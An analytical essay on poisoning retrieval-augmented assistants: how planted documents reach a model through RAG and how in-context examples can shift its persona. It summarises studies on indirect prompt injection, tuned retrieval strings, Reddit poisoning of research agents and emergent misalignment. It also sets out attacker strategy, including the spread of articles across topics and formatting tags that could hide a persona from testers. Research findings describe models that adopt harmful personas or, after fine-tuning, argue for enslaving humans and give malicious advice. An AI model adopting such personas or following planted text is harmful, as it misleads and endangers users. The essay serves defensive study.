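# Planting examples in retrieved documents to shift an AI assistant's values

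## What the attack is and how it differs from giving commands

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text during training and then stay fixed until their developer trains them again. To make up for this, many assistants use software that searches web pages, a code repository or a company's own documents before the model answers. The model reads the results along with the user's question, so anyone who can write to those sources can supply text that the model reads.

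The best-known way to abuse this opening is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text the model reads to get the model to obey them as if they came from the user or operator. In a less familiar attack, the attacker uses no commands but publishes text that shows a way of behaving, such as transcripts in which an assistant sneers at careful customers. The attacker hopes that a model which reads the text will take on that character and keep it when the subject changes. A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next answer. The attack would work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets).

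### From a document to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and puts the best matches into the model's input before the model answers. For example, a company's help assistant might draw on 10,000 articles.

Before any customer asks a question, the software cuts the articles into passages. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) built test systems with passages of 512 or 768 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Neighbouring passages overlapped by 64 or 100 tokens, in case a cut split relevant information. At 512 tokens with an overlap of 64, an article of 1,500 tokens yields four passages, so the company has about 40,000 passages in total. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the software stores in an index. Texts with similar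 meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

Now a customer asks how to move the company's program to a new laptop. The embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *d* of every passage. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe cosine similarity as the most widely used score:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

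The score runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The search step ranks the passages by score and gives the model the k highest-ranking passages (the top-k). The company has set k = 5, the value Chang and colleagues used in their experiments. The model reads at most 2,560 of the roughly 15 million tokens of help articles, along with the customer's question, and then writes its reply.

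Suppose the company accepts articles from customers and partners, and an outsider gets 20 planted documents into the collection. A planted document is text an attacker publishes or inserts so that an assistant will retrieve it. Each of the 20 consists of example conversations between a customer and an assistant in which the assistant shows contempt for caution. For example, it laughs at a customer who wants a backup, or treats reading the warranty as a weakness.

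The 20 planted articles make up 0.2 per cent of the collection. The search step chooses passages by similarity to the question, so the planted articles may never surface for most questions and may surface nearly every time for a question they closely resemble. If it chose its five passages at random, a planted one would come up for about one question in a hundred. Across 432 configurations, Pereira and colleagues estimated that raising k from 2 to 5 made a planted passage about nine percentage points more likely to reach the model. The software gives the model passages rather than whole articles, so the model may read the middle of a planted conversation without its beginning.

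### Which message the passage arrives in

A chat model receives its context as a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds the service's standing rules. User messages hold what the person types, assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs such as a search engine. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, adds a developer role for the firms that build applications and reserves the system role for OpenAI.

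When the model calls a search tool, the retrieved passages come back in a tool message. In simpler systems, the application runs the search and pastes the results into the user message. OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Two help assistants that search the same articles can therefore receive the same planted passage in different roles, one in a tool message and the other in a user message.

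The application sets each message's role, so the outsider cannot write a real assistant message. The outsider can, however, write a demonstration, an example laid out as a question with the assistant's supposed answer, which can prompt the model to answer similarly. The application still treats this text as tool output, but the model may distinguish it less sharply from a real assistant message. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, pointed out that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" before the model processes it, and argued that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. Willison was writing about commands. A demonstration contains a pattern to continue rather than a command to obey, so a model that had learned to refuse commands from tool messages might still copy the behaviour it finds there.

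### Four aims of planted text

Planted text can carry a false fact. For example, an article in the help collection might say that the office printer has a seven-year warranty when the warranty is really two years, and the assistant would repeat the error to anyone who asks. Pereira and colleagues studied this kind of attack by picking a wrong answer to each test question, generating a passage that promoted it in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone, and measuring how often the system's reply adopted it. The harm is limited to the question that the passage was written to answer.

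A command, by contrast, might be one line in an article telling any AI that reads it to end its replies with the word "pineapple". Chang and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because the command reaches the model through a document rather than from the user. OpenAI gives a similar example of a web page containing a request for visiting language models to add a "Read more" link to their answers. Under the Model Spec, the models should leave the link out.

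An attacker plants slanted documents to cause a stance shift, a change in the side an assistant takes on the topic they discuss. For example, the attacker might plant ten articles arguing that standing desks are a waste of money. Every statement in them may be true, but they leave out the favourable evidence. After retrieving them, the assistant starts advising against standing desks, but it still answers questions about office chairs or holiday pay as it did before.

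The 20 articles of scornful conversations are meant to cause a value shift, a change in how an assistant answers questions unrelated to the planted text. After the assistant reads a few of them, a user asks whether to test the smoke alarm before a holiday, and the assistant replies that only nervous people bother, though none of the planted articles mentioned alarms. The articles have changed the assistant's persona, the character it displays through its tone, stated preferences and judgements across topics.

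The test for a value shift is whether the answer to an unrelated question changes. A model's replies vary, so the tester has to ask many times and compare rates. The comparison should be with an ordinary help article of the same length rather than an empty context, because any long document might have the same effect. "Unrelated" also comes in degrees. If the planted conversations mock people who back up their laptops, a careless answer about backing up a phone could still be a stance on backups. A careless answer about smoke alarms is better evidence, and one about signing a contract unread is even better. Researchers who study training call this kind of broad change emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on unrelated questions after exposure to a narrow set of bad examples.

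RAG makes this attack harder because the search step selects passages that resemble the question. A question about smoke alarms will not by itself retrieve a planted conversation about laptops. Either the planted text must already be in the context from an earlier question in the same session, or the attacker must plant articles on many subjects, all in the same scornful character, so that a wide range of questions will retrieve one. An attacker who only wants to spread a false fact does not have this problem, because the question that retrieves the passage is also the one whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt.

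A command can also be used to change an assistant's values. For example, a hidden line in a document could order the assistant to despise caution. A filter that looks for orders addressed to an AI could catch that line, but it would be less likely to catch example conversations planted for the same purpose. Those show a customer asking a question and an assistant replying, as many honest help pages do.

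### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker is an outsider who can write to sources the assistant reads, for example by publishing web pages, contributing to a public code repository or editing a shared knowledge base. The attacker cannot change the model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the search software.

Chang and colleagues restrict the attacker even further. Their attacker can add only one item, cannot see the rest of the collection, and has no access to the internals of the search step or the model. The attacker can, however, send text to the embedding model's public interface and get vectors back. Chang and colleagues consider this position realistic wherever a collection takes in text from unverified parties, as the web and email inboxes do. The outsider at the help company is in a better position, with 20 articles to work with.

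The attacker also can't control what customers ask or where the splitting software cuts the planted conversations. Genuine articles compete for the five places and may show the assistant behaving well right next to a planted passage. But an outsider who is also a customer can question the help assistant to see whether the planted articles have had any effect, then revise them.

Text on the open web may also end up in a future model's training data. An attack by that route changes the model's weights and is a separate problem with its own literature.

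### When influence is legitimate

Companies install RAG so that an assistant will change its answers based on the evidence in the documents it retrieves. If an article reports that version 4 of a backup tool corrupts files, the assistant should stop recommending version 4, even if an outsider wrote the article, as long as the report is accurate.

The attack could change how the assistant judges and behaves without authorisation. The 20 planted articles show an assistant acting as though caution were foolish, but they give no evidence that it is. Even a real argument would justify changing only the judgments it bears on. A well-documented essay on exaggerated software warnings could reasonably lead an assistant to take pop-up alerts less seriously, but not smoke alarms.

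Authority matters as well as evidence when an assistant takes on a new persona. A user who asks the assistant to read a novelist's letters and reply in the same voice has authorized that persona, but nobody has authorized it if the same letters just happen to appear in search results.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from fixed "root" rules down through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines, which are weak defaults. Tool outputs and quoted text rank below all of these. They have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Users and developers can give such text authority, sometimes without saying so. A random web page "should not be trusted at all", but someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file. This exception for trusted text could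 hurt the help company if its developer message tells the assistant to follow the guidance in the help articles, because that arguably gives authority to all 10,020 of them.

The rule on retrieved text is about instructions, though, and the planted conversations contain none. OpenAI also gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority, so a passage gains none by imitating them. If the model copies the behaviour anyway, it is being influenced in a way that the ranking of instructions does not govern.

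Other parts of OpenAI's guidance come closer to addressing this attack. The same Model Spec says that lower-level content should not affect how the model interprets higher-level principles, and it mentions attempts to confuse the assistant into playing a different persona. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Tone and style are guidelines, which context can shift. By these standards, a help assistant that turns curt after reading curt transcripts has broken a weak default at most, while one that starts to play down real risks has given up a default that nobody with authority told it to drop.

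OpenAI replaced that version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new one as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the ranking of authority "fundamentally unchanged" and notes that manipulation by third parties is now listed as a separate risk. A new section covers memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under this section the model should not use context merely because it is there, and should never let preferences inferred from context override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. That protects the help company if its system prompt explicitly asks for careful advice. If the prompt only asks for friendly answers to product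 questions, this rule does not protect careful advice, because no explicit instruction requires it.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes the factors and priorities that the company wants Claude to weigh in reaching its own overall judgement. Anthropic names three "principals" among whom Claude must balance its helpfulness: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Whoever wrote a retrieved article is none of these. An approach built on judgement could cope better with planted conversations than one built on ranked instructions, since judgement still applies when there are no instructions to rank. Planted conversations could also do more damage to such an approach, because a value shift changes the judgement itself.

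Both companies are describing intended behaviour. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and a model may generalise from its training in unintended ways.

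## How planted text gets retrieved

A developer's guidance on retrieved text matters only once a planted passage has reached the model, and most planted text would never get that far. Since the search step passes on only the k best matches, a planted passage *p* needs no particular similarity score to get through. For a question *q*, it has to beat the weakest genuine passage that would otherwise make the cut:

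$$\text{sim}(q,p) > s_k(q)$$

Here $s_k(q)$ is the score of the k-th best genuine passage. Suppose a customer of the help company asks how to move the program to a new laptop, and the five best help passages score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. A planted passage that scores 0.72 comes fourth and pushes out the passage that scores 0.69. Each further place is harder to take. To take two places, the attacker's second-best passage must beat the company's fourth-best, and to take all five, the attacker's fifth-best must beat the company's best.

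### Two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacker's task into two conditions. The planted text must rank in the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Text that meets one condition may fail the other. A bare copy of the question would rank very high but would not change the model's answer, while a persuasive false article might rank too low for the model to see it. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one for each condition. In the version that needs no access to the search software, the retrieval piece is the question itself.

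They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in collections of millions of passages, and the model gave the attacker's answer more than nine times in ten. Their comparison attacks show why both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, a standard test set with passages from Wikipedia, strings of meaningless characters tuned to resemble each question filled 99 per cent of the top-five places but produced the attacker's answer for only 1 per cent of questions. The persuasive text alone filled 48 per cent of the places and produced the attacker's answer for 69 per cent of questions. Putting the question in front of it raised those figures to 96 and 97 per cent.

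An attack can succeed with fewer than five planted texts per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only one, which presented the false answer as news. The text acknowledged the old answer, described invented events that had overturned it and listed authorities that now agreed. This worked for 61 to 91 per cent of questions, depending on the test set and model. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text per question, worked for 22 to 46 per cent.

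These results are better evidence about persuasion than about retrieval, because Lu and colleagues searched only small samples of the full collections. For Natural Questions, they indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages were planted. Planted text made up 47 per cent of the top-five results, about what a random draw would give. In their largest main test, with 9,139 genuine passages, a planted document appeared in the top five for 66 per cent of questions, including cases where the document was written for a different question.

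Chang and colleagues ran a much harder test of retrieval, planting one item for each of 100 questions in each of 11 standard search collections. Each item contained a command and, on its own, never reached the top five results in any collection. They then added a short string of tuned tokens to the front of each item. To find the string, their program starts with 5,000 random candidates, gets each one's vector from the embedding model, keeps the best-scoring fifth and generates similar ones for the next round. Thirty rounds take 150,000 requests and cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. In seven of the collections, adding five to ten tokens brought the item into the top five almost every time.

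The attack's success depended on how many genuine passages already fitted the question well, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.75 on average where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. This is slightly reassuring for the help company, because well-covered topics are harder to attack.

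The tuned string also works in front of other texts. In one test it raised their similarity to the question from around −0.1 to as high as 0.76. An attacker could presumably put it in front of a scornful conversation instead of a command. But the string is specific to its question and often to the embedding model. When the search used OpenAI's model, strings tuned on other models brought the text into the top five results for at most 30 per cent of questions.

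The attacker also has to know where to publish. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The RAG Paradox* that assistants reveal this when they cite sources to earn users' trust. The citations show which sites an assistant draws on and what kind of wording ranks well there. In small live tests, Choi and colleagues planted pages on such sites. Perplexity, an AI search service, cited these pages for five of ten everyday questions and seven of ten product questions. ChatGPT cited them for one of ten in each group.

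| Study | Genuine texts searched | Planted texts per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million | 5 | Attacker's answer for 97, 99 and 91% of questions |
| Choi and colleagues | 2.7 and 5.2 million | 5 | Planted text retrieved and correct answer missing for 82–84% and 92–96% |
| Chang and colleagues | Up to 8.8 million | 1 | Planted text in the top five for nearly all questions in most collections |
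| Lu and colleagues | 115–127, 200 and 9,139 | 1 | Attacker's answer for 86–91, 74–80 and 61–63% |

Many real systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list, and some combine vector search with keyword search. Chang and colleagues didn't test either step. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) treats both splitting and reranking as obstacles, and proposes planted passages that still make sense when the software cuts them out of a longer text. Splitting also makes more work for the outsider at the help company, who would have to tune each passage separately because a tuned string at the top of a 1,500-token article helps only the first of its four passages.

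Pereira and colleagues estimated that, compared with keyword search, a planted passage was 17 percentage points less likely to reach the model under graph-based search, which follows links between related documents, but only four points less likely under vector search. Their planted passages opened with the question, which suits keyword matching, so the gap might be smaller for other text. Also searching a second, clean copy of the collection lowered the planted passage's rank by about 1.7 places.

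### Reaching questions the attacker cannot foresee

All of these attacks start from a known question, but an attacker who wants to shift an assistant's values does not have one. The attacker can get around this in three ways.

The attacker can plant a passage for every topic, which is less work than planting one for every question because one passage can match many wordings. In *TROPT* (2026), ten tuned passages in a collection of eight million reached the top ten results for most questions about Harry Potter, including questions not used in the tuning. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes a similar attack with one, five or ten passages per topic. The attack had some success even on the questions furthest from the rest of the topic.

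The best-known result of this kind is in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell. They studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report from the results. They found that these agents visited the same few forum threads and videos however the user worded the question. In June 2026, 404 Media covered the research in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, reporting that 13 words on a site such as Reddit could sway the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

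Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each group they picked the user-written page that came up most often. Their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's search snippet on its way to the agent, so nothing was posted online. The altered snippet reached the agent in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. The final report named the invented product in 38 to 51 per cent of those runs, or 22 to 37 per cent of all runs.

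These rates apply within a narrow topic, such as cancelling one company's internet service, and Zhang and colleagues chose each page using the same questions they then tested. On a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the planted text reached the agent 21.5 per cent of the time and the invented compound appeared in the report 10 per cent of the time. The evidence for commercial AI products is indirect because Zhang and colleagues could only count their citations. User-written sites made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent in OpenAI Deep Research.

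A thirteen-word text can name a restaurant but is hardly long enough to show an assistant at work. Zhang and colleagues ran a test more relevant to planted conversations. They added about 130 words, enough for one or two short exchanges, to the end of full Reddit threads. The planted text was at most 4 per cent of what the agent retrieved, but the report named the product in 30 to 53 per cent of the runs where the agent retrieved that text.

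When planted conversations cover many topics, each question retrieves the one on its own subject. Twenty articles containing these conversations might therefore produce 20 local changes, all in the same scornful tone, rather than a general shift in values. Customers could suffer much the same harm either way, but the local changes would not show that the assistant's character had changed.

A single passage that matches almost any question would avoid this, but geometry is against it. Take *n* questions whose vectors all have similarity *c* to one another. The vector *d* that serves them all best points towards their average, and its similarity to each question is

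$$\text{sim}(q_i,d) = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches the square root of *c*. For 100 questions with nothing in common (*c* = 0), the best possible passage scores 0.1 against each. With *c* = 0.3, it scores 0.55. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the fifth-best genuine passage averaged about 0.64 in one of the easiest collections. A universal passage could match that score for every question only if *c* were about 0.4, which would require an embedding model that gives even unrelated questions rather similar vectors.

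Using several passages makes it easier to match many questions, since each passage has to cover only some of them. *UniC-RAG* (2025) tunes a small number of texts together against a large and varied set of questions, and it outperformed earlier attacks. Once retrieved, the text must also influence the answer. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, meaningless strings produced by a method for matching questions indiscriminately changed almost no answers.

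The third option is to get one planted passage into the context early so that it affects later answers in the session. Unlike the other two, this option doesn't require the planted text to match the question whose answer changes. It works only if the application keeps old passages in the context and the shift in the assistant's values lasts.

### What 20 articles can reach

Splitting turns the outsider's 20 articles into 80 passages, four from each. At most five can appear for any one question, and those five might come from as few as two articles or as many as five.

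How many questions the planted passages reach depends mainly on how the outsider spreads them. Suppose customers' questions fall into 100 topics of equal size. The Cornell results suggest that a planted passage surfaces for roughly 60 per cent of questions on its topic if the topic is narrow, and roughly 20 per cent if it is loose. Those rates come from web search and may not carry over to a help collection, so the results below are only a guide to scale.

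| How the outsider spreads 20 articles | Questions on a covered topic | Questions reached at a 60% rate | Questions reached at a 20% rate | Most planted articles in one top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one topic | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 5 |
| Five on each of four topics | 4% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 5 |
| One on each of 20 topics | 20% | 12% | 4% | 1 |

Extra articles on the same topic would raise the rates somewhat, but much less than moving the articles to new topics would. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages per topic instead of one, the planted text reached the agents in 66 to 88 per cent of runs.

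The outsider has to choose between reaching more customers and supplying more of the passages the model reads for each question. If all the articles cover one topic, all five passages could be planted scornful conversations, but only for at most one question in a hundred. If the articles are spread over 20 topics, they reach far more customers, but the model will often read one planted passage alongside four genuine ones.

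Customers ask about some topics more than others, which helps the attacker. If the 20 most popular topics attract 60 per cent of all questions, one article on each would reach between 12 and 36 per cent of all questions at the same rates. But popular topics probably also have the most genuine articles competing with the planted ones. The best targets are topics that customers often ask about but the company has barely covered.

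A lasting effect would change these figures more than any redistribution of the articles. If a share *s* of questions brings up a planted passage, a session of *n* questions has a $1-(1-s)^n$ chance of bringing up at least one. Over ten questions, that chance is 34 per cent if the share is 4 per cent, and 72 per cent if it is 12 per cent. The true figures would be lower, because people tend to stay on one subject within a session.

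### Who can write, and how the software selects text

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a new page competes with everything a search engine has indexed. Adding a comment to a page that already ranks well avoids most of that competition. Companies seem to have noticed this. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a biohacking forum accuse peptide sellers of posting there to sway chatbots. Moderators can delete such posts, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive. Some topics also have few suitable pages. On weight-loss supplements, two of the three agents found no user-written page that came up for more than one question.

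Planted conversations on Reddit are also hard to retrieve in full because the site blocks simple page requests. The three agents normally saw only a search snippet of about 25 words. Assistants whose developers have better access to the site could read whole threads.

Internal knowledge bases usually have fewer writers. Zou and colleagues suggest that an insider could plant the text, while Zhang and colleagues consider write access to private or curated collections an unrealistic assumption in many cases. The help company, however, accepts articles from customers and partners, and anyone who knows an email address can add to that mailbox. Chang and colleagues tested planted emails in an Enron employee's archived mail, using ten frequently asked questions and one planted email for each. The emails with a tuned string reached the top five results in at least 98 per cent of cases, although the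 agents often reworded the question before searching. Emails that only repeated the question did worse, with a rate as low as 56 per cent in one task.

An internal collection has one advantage over a forum thread as a place to plant conversations. The search step compares passages directly with the question and returns up to 512 tokens of each, without first checking whether other sites link to the page or other readers liked it.

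Anyone can propose a change to a public code repository, but a maintainer normally has to accept it. An attacker can avoid that review by publishing a separate repository and waiting for developers to download it. Coding agents often find files by name or by searching for exact text, so a file's location and name matter more than its similarity to the user's question.

Many coding agents automatically load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, with no search needed. An attacker who can change that file can get planted text loaded for every question, related or not, which none of the 20 help articles could do. The agent is also supposed to follow this file, so example conversations in it would carry more authority than a search result. However, a careful maintainer has an obvious reason to check a short file that affects every session.

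## How examples in the context can change a model's general behaviour

Suppose the search step retrieves a planted passage in which an assistant mocks a customer for wanting a backup. If the model treats the exchange as evidence of what sort of assistant is speaking, rather than as a view about backups, the passage could change a later answer about smoke alarms. Researchers first saw narrow examples affect behaviour on other topics when they used such examples in training.

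### Broad effects from narrow training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It argued that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave users malicious advice. When Betley and colleagues added a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security, this broad effect did not appear. The effect evidently depended on what the code implied about its writer.

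*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which experts failed to predict that training a model to misbehave on one subject can make it misbehave generally. Soligo and colleagues investigated why this happens when misbehaving only on that subject would also satisfy the examples. A model can learn the narrow behaviour, but they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs to produce it. The general behaviour fitted the training data better and withstood disturbance better. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that training had strengthened something the model already contained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the general misbehaviour to persona features in the model's internal representations.

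Some researchers doubt the persona explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same examples in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the effect by about half. If the model had simply become evil, its answers should not depend so much on distance or format. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, also doubt that the persona is consistent.

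Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the context, which is closer to what the outsider at the help company can do. They put eight demonstrations of evil answers before each of 2,000 ordinary user questions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, four models averaged 17, against 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50 under a system prompt telling them to be evil. The harm from the demonstrations did not fade as questions moved away from the insecure code, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and prompting work differently. But the prompted models had never seen that code, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect of a demonstration fades as questions move away from the demonstration.

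### Working out who is speaking

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a wide range of text, and the best prediction depends on who is writing. If a support agent's first three replies in a transcript are rude, the fourth will probably be rude too, whatever the customer asks. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* calls this contextual inference and argues that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context. Developers later train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), that training moves a model towards the assistant persona but ties it to that persona only loosely.

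Examples of bad behaviour on one subject fit more than one explanation. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that a broad persona can become the likelier explanation because it accounts for varied evidence all at once. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of one in 100 to an assistant that scorns backups but is otherwise normal, and the same probability to a quirk about warranties and to one about passwords. It assigns one in 10,000 to an assistant that scorns caution in general. After conversations about backups alone, the narrow quirk is 100 times likelier than the general character. After conversations on all three subjects, the general character is 100 times likelier, because the probability of three unconnected quirks is one in a million.

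By this reasoning, an attacker who wants to shift the assistant's values would do better to show the same attitude on several subjects within one passage. But that passage would match each customer's question less closely, so it would rank lower in the search.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea of inference into a formula. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers as a given persona after reading *N* examples of it. Then

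$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the persona, which is zero when *P* is one half. The prior, *b*, is the log-odds before the model has read any examples, and it is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed. The second term is the accumulated evidence. Here *γ* sets how much the examples count, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples lose force. (The full formula has another term for researchers who alter the model's internal activity directly, which an outsider cannot do.)

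If *b* = −5, *γ* = 2 and *α* = 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the log-odds are −5 plus twice the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 3 | 95% |
| 25 | 5 | 99% |

Plotted, these probabilities make an S-shaped curve. The first example adds about four percentage points, the fifth and sixth add about ten each, and by the twentieth there is almost nothing left to add. The persona becomes more likely than not at

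$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} = \left(\frac{5}{2}\right)^2 = 6.25$$

When training suppresses the persona more firmly, the model needs more examples to reach this point. With *b* = −10, it needs 25, four times as many.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They showed it up to 128 example exchanges. In each one, the user asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the assistant answered yes or no as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The persona's answer was "no" for half of the statements, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit it, and it also predicted the crossover point well. The model picked up the persona's answers, but each test question was of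 the same kind as the examples before it, so the experiment does not show that the persona spread to other subjects.

If the formula held for planted passages, the best way for an attacker to spread the 20 articles across topics would depend on how firmly the assistant was trained. Suppose each passage holds four short exchanges. If the articles cover 20 topics, the model reads four examples at a time, and the articles reach at most 12 per cent of questions. If they all cover one topic, the model reads up to 20 examples, but the articles reach only 0.6 per cent of questions. With *b* = −5, spreading the articles out produces the persona in about 3.2 per cent of all answers, and concentrating them produces it in about 0.6 per cent. With *b* = −10, which represents a more firmly trained assistant, the figures are about 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. The attacker would then do better to cover fewer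 topics, but would reach far fewer customers. These figures overstate the attacker's success, because they assume that an exchange in a search result counts for as much as one of the assistant's own earlier answers.

### The experiment with facts about Hitler

Berczi and colleagues tested whether a persona picked up from the context spreads to unrelated questions. Their examples were questions and answers giving biographical facts about Hitler, each true and harmless by itself. The answers give details such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, favourite music and daily habits, and none expresses a political or moral opinion.

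Berczi and colleagues put between zero and 32 of these facts into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, and then asked one more question. Five questions tested identity, such as the model's name and its mother's name. Five others came from research on emergent misalignment and were unrelated to the facts. These covered, for example, what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about gender roles and whom it would invite to a dinner party of historical figures. The researchers asked each question 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. It scored answers to the unrelated questions for alignment from 0 to 100.

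The model identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. The increase followed an S-shaped curve that fitted the formula well. As the model identified as Hitler more often, its average alignment score on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Elsewhere, Berczi and colleagues put Llama's alignment at 20 to 30 per cent with 32 facts, which is hard to reconcile with 53 unless the two figures measure different things.

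A good part of the fall is due to the choice of questions. On a wider set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, the average score fell only from about 91 to 74. Many of these questions, especially those about AI and society, gave the persona little chance to show. But the fall was also smaller on the wider set's emergent-misalignment questions alone, from about 91 to 68. A customer's question about moving a program to a new laptop doesn't prompt a Hitler persona the way a question about a dinner party of historical figures does, so the smaller fall on the wider set is the better guide to what a help company might see.

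Other models were harder to influence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 adopted the name in at most about 90 per cent of answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest to influence.

Which model shifted more depended on the character. Berczi and colleagues also used examples about the Terminator, the film robot that is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With the 1984 version, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44 per cent of the time after a single example and levelled off at 70 to 79 per cent, while Llama reached only about 30 per cent after 32 examples. With the 1995 version, both models stayed between 2 and 8 per cent. Examples about Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington produced answers fitting those presidents 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

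Three other data sets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had changed models' behaviour in earlier fine-tuning research but produced essentially no change when placed in the context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think that examples in the context work only when they point to a coherent character that the model already knows well from its training text. A list of dishes does not suggest any particular character. The scornful assistant in the planted help articles is an intermediate case, because it has no name or biography but is a familiar type. An attacker could not assume that it would work as well as the Hitler examples.

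In the full paper that followed, Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models. It took 3 to 10 facts for the models to adopt the identity in more than half of their answers. Models fully adopted harmless characters with almost no misalignment, but with harmful characters they expressed the character's views on unrelated questions up to 80 per cent of the time. So the danger comes from what the model already associates with the character, and the facts only identify the character. This also makes the text hard to filter. Content filters flagged 3 per cent of the inputs built from biographical facts, compared with 24 to 33 per cent for an equivalent direct instruction.

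### A switch in the formatting, and evidence for the other side

Berczi and colleagues found that formatting could turn the persona on and off. They mixed facts about Hitler, each between a start tag and an end tag, with an equal number of untagged answers in which the assistant said, for instance, that as an AI it had no birthplace. When the next question had the tags, Llama identified as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the normal assistant. Swapping the tags reversed the result, which shows that the persona depended on the tags rather than the content of the facts.

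If a model ties a persona to the format of the examples, an attacker could use this to hide the persona from anyone who tests the assistant with ordinary questions. It may also work against the attacker, because a search result usually looks different from a customer's message, and the model might not carry the persona over to its replies to customers.

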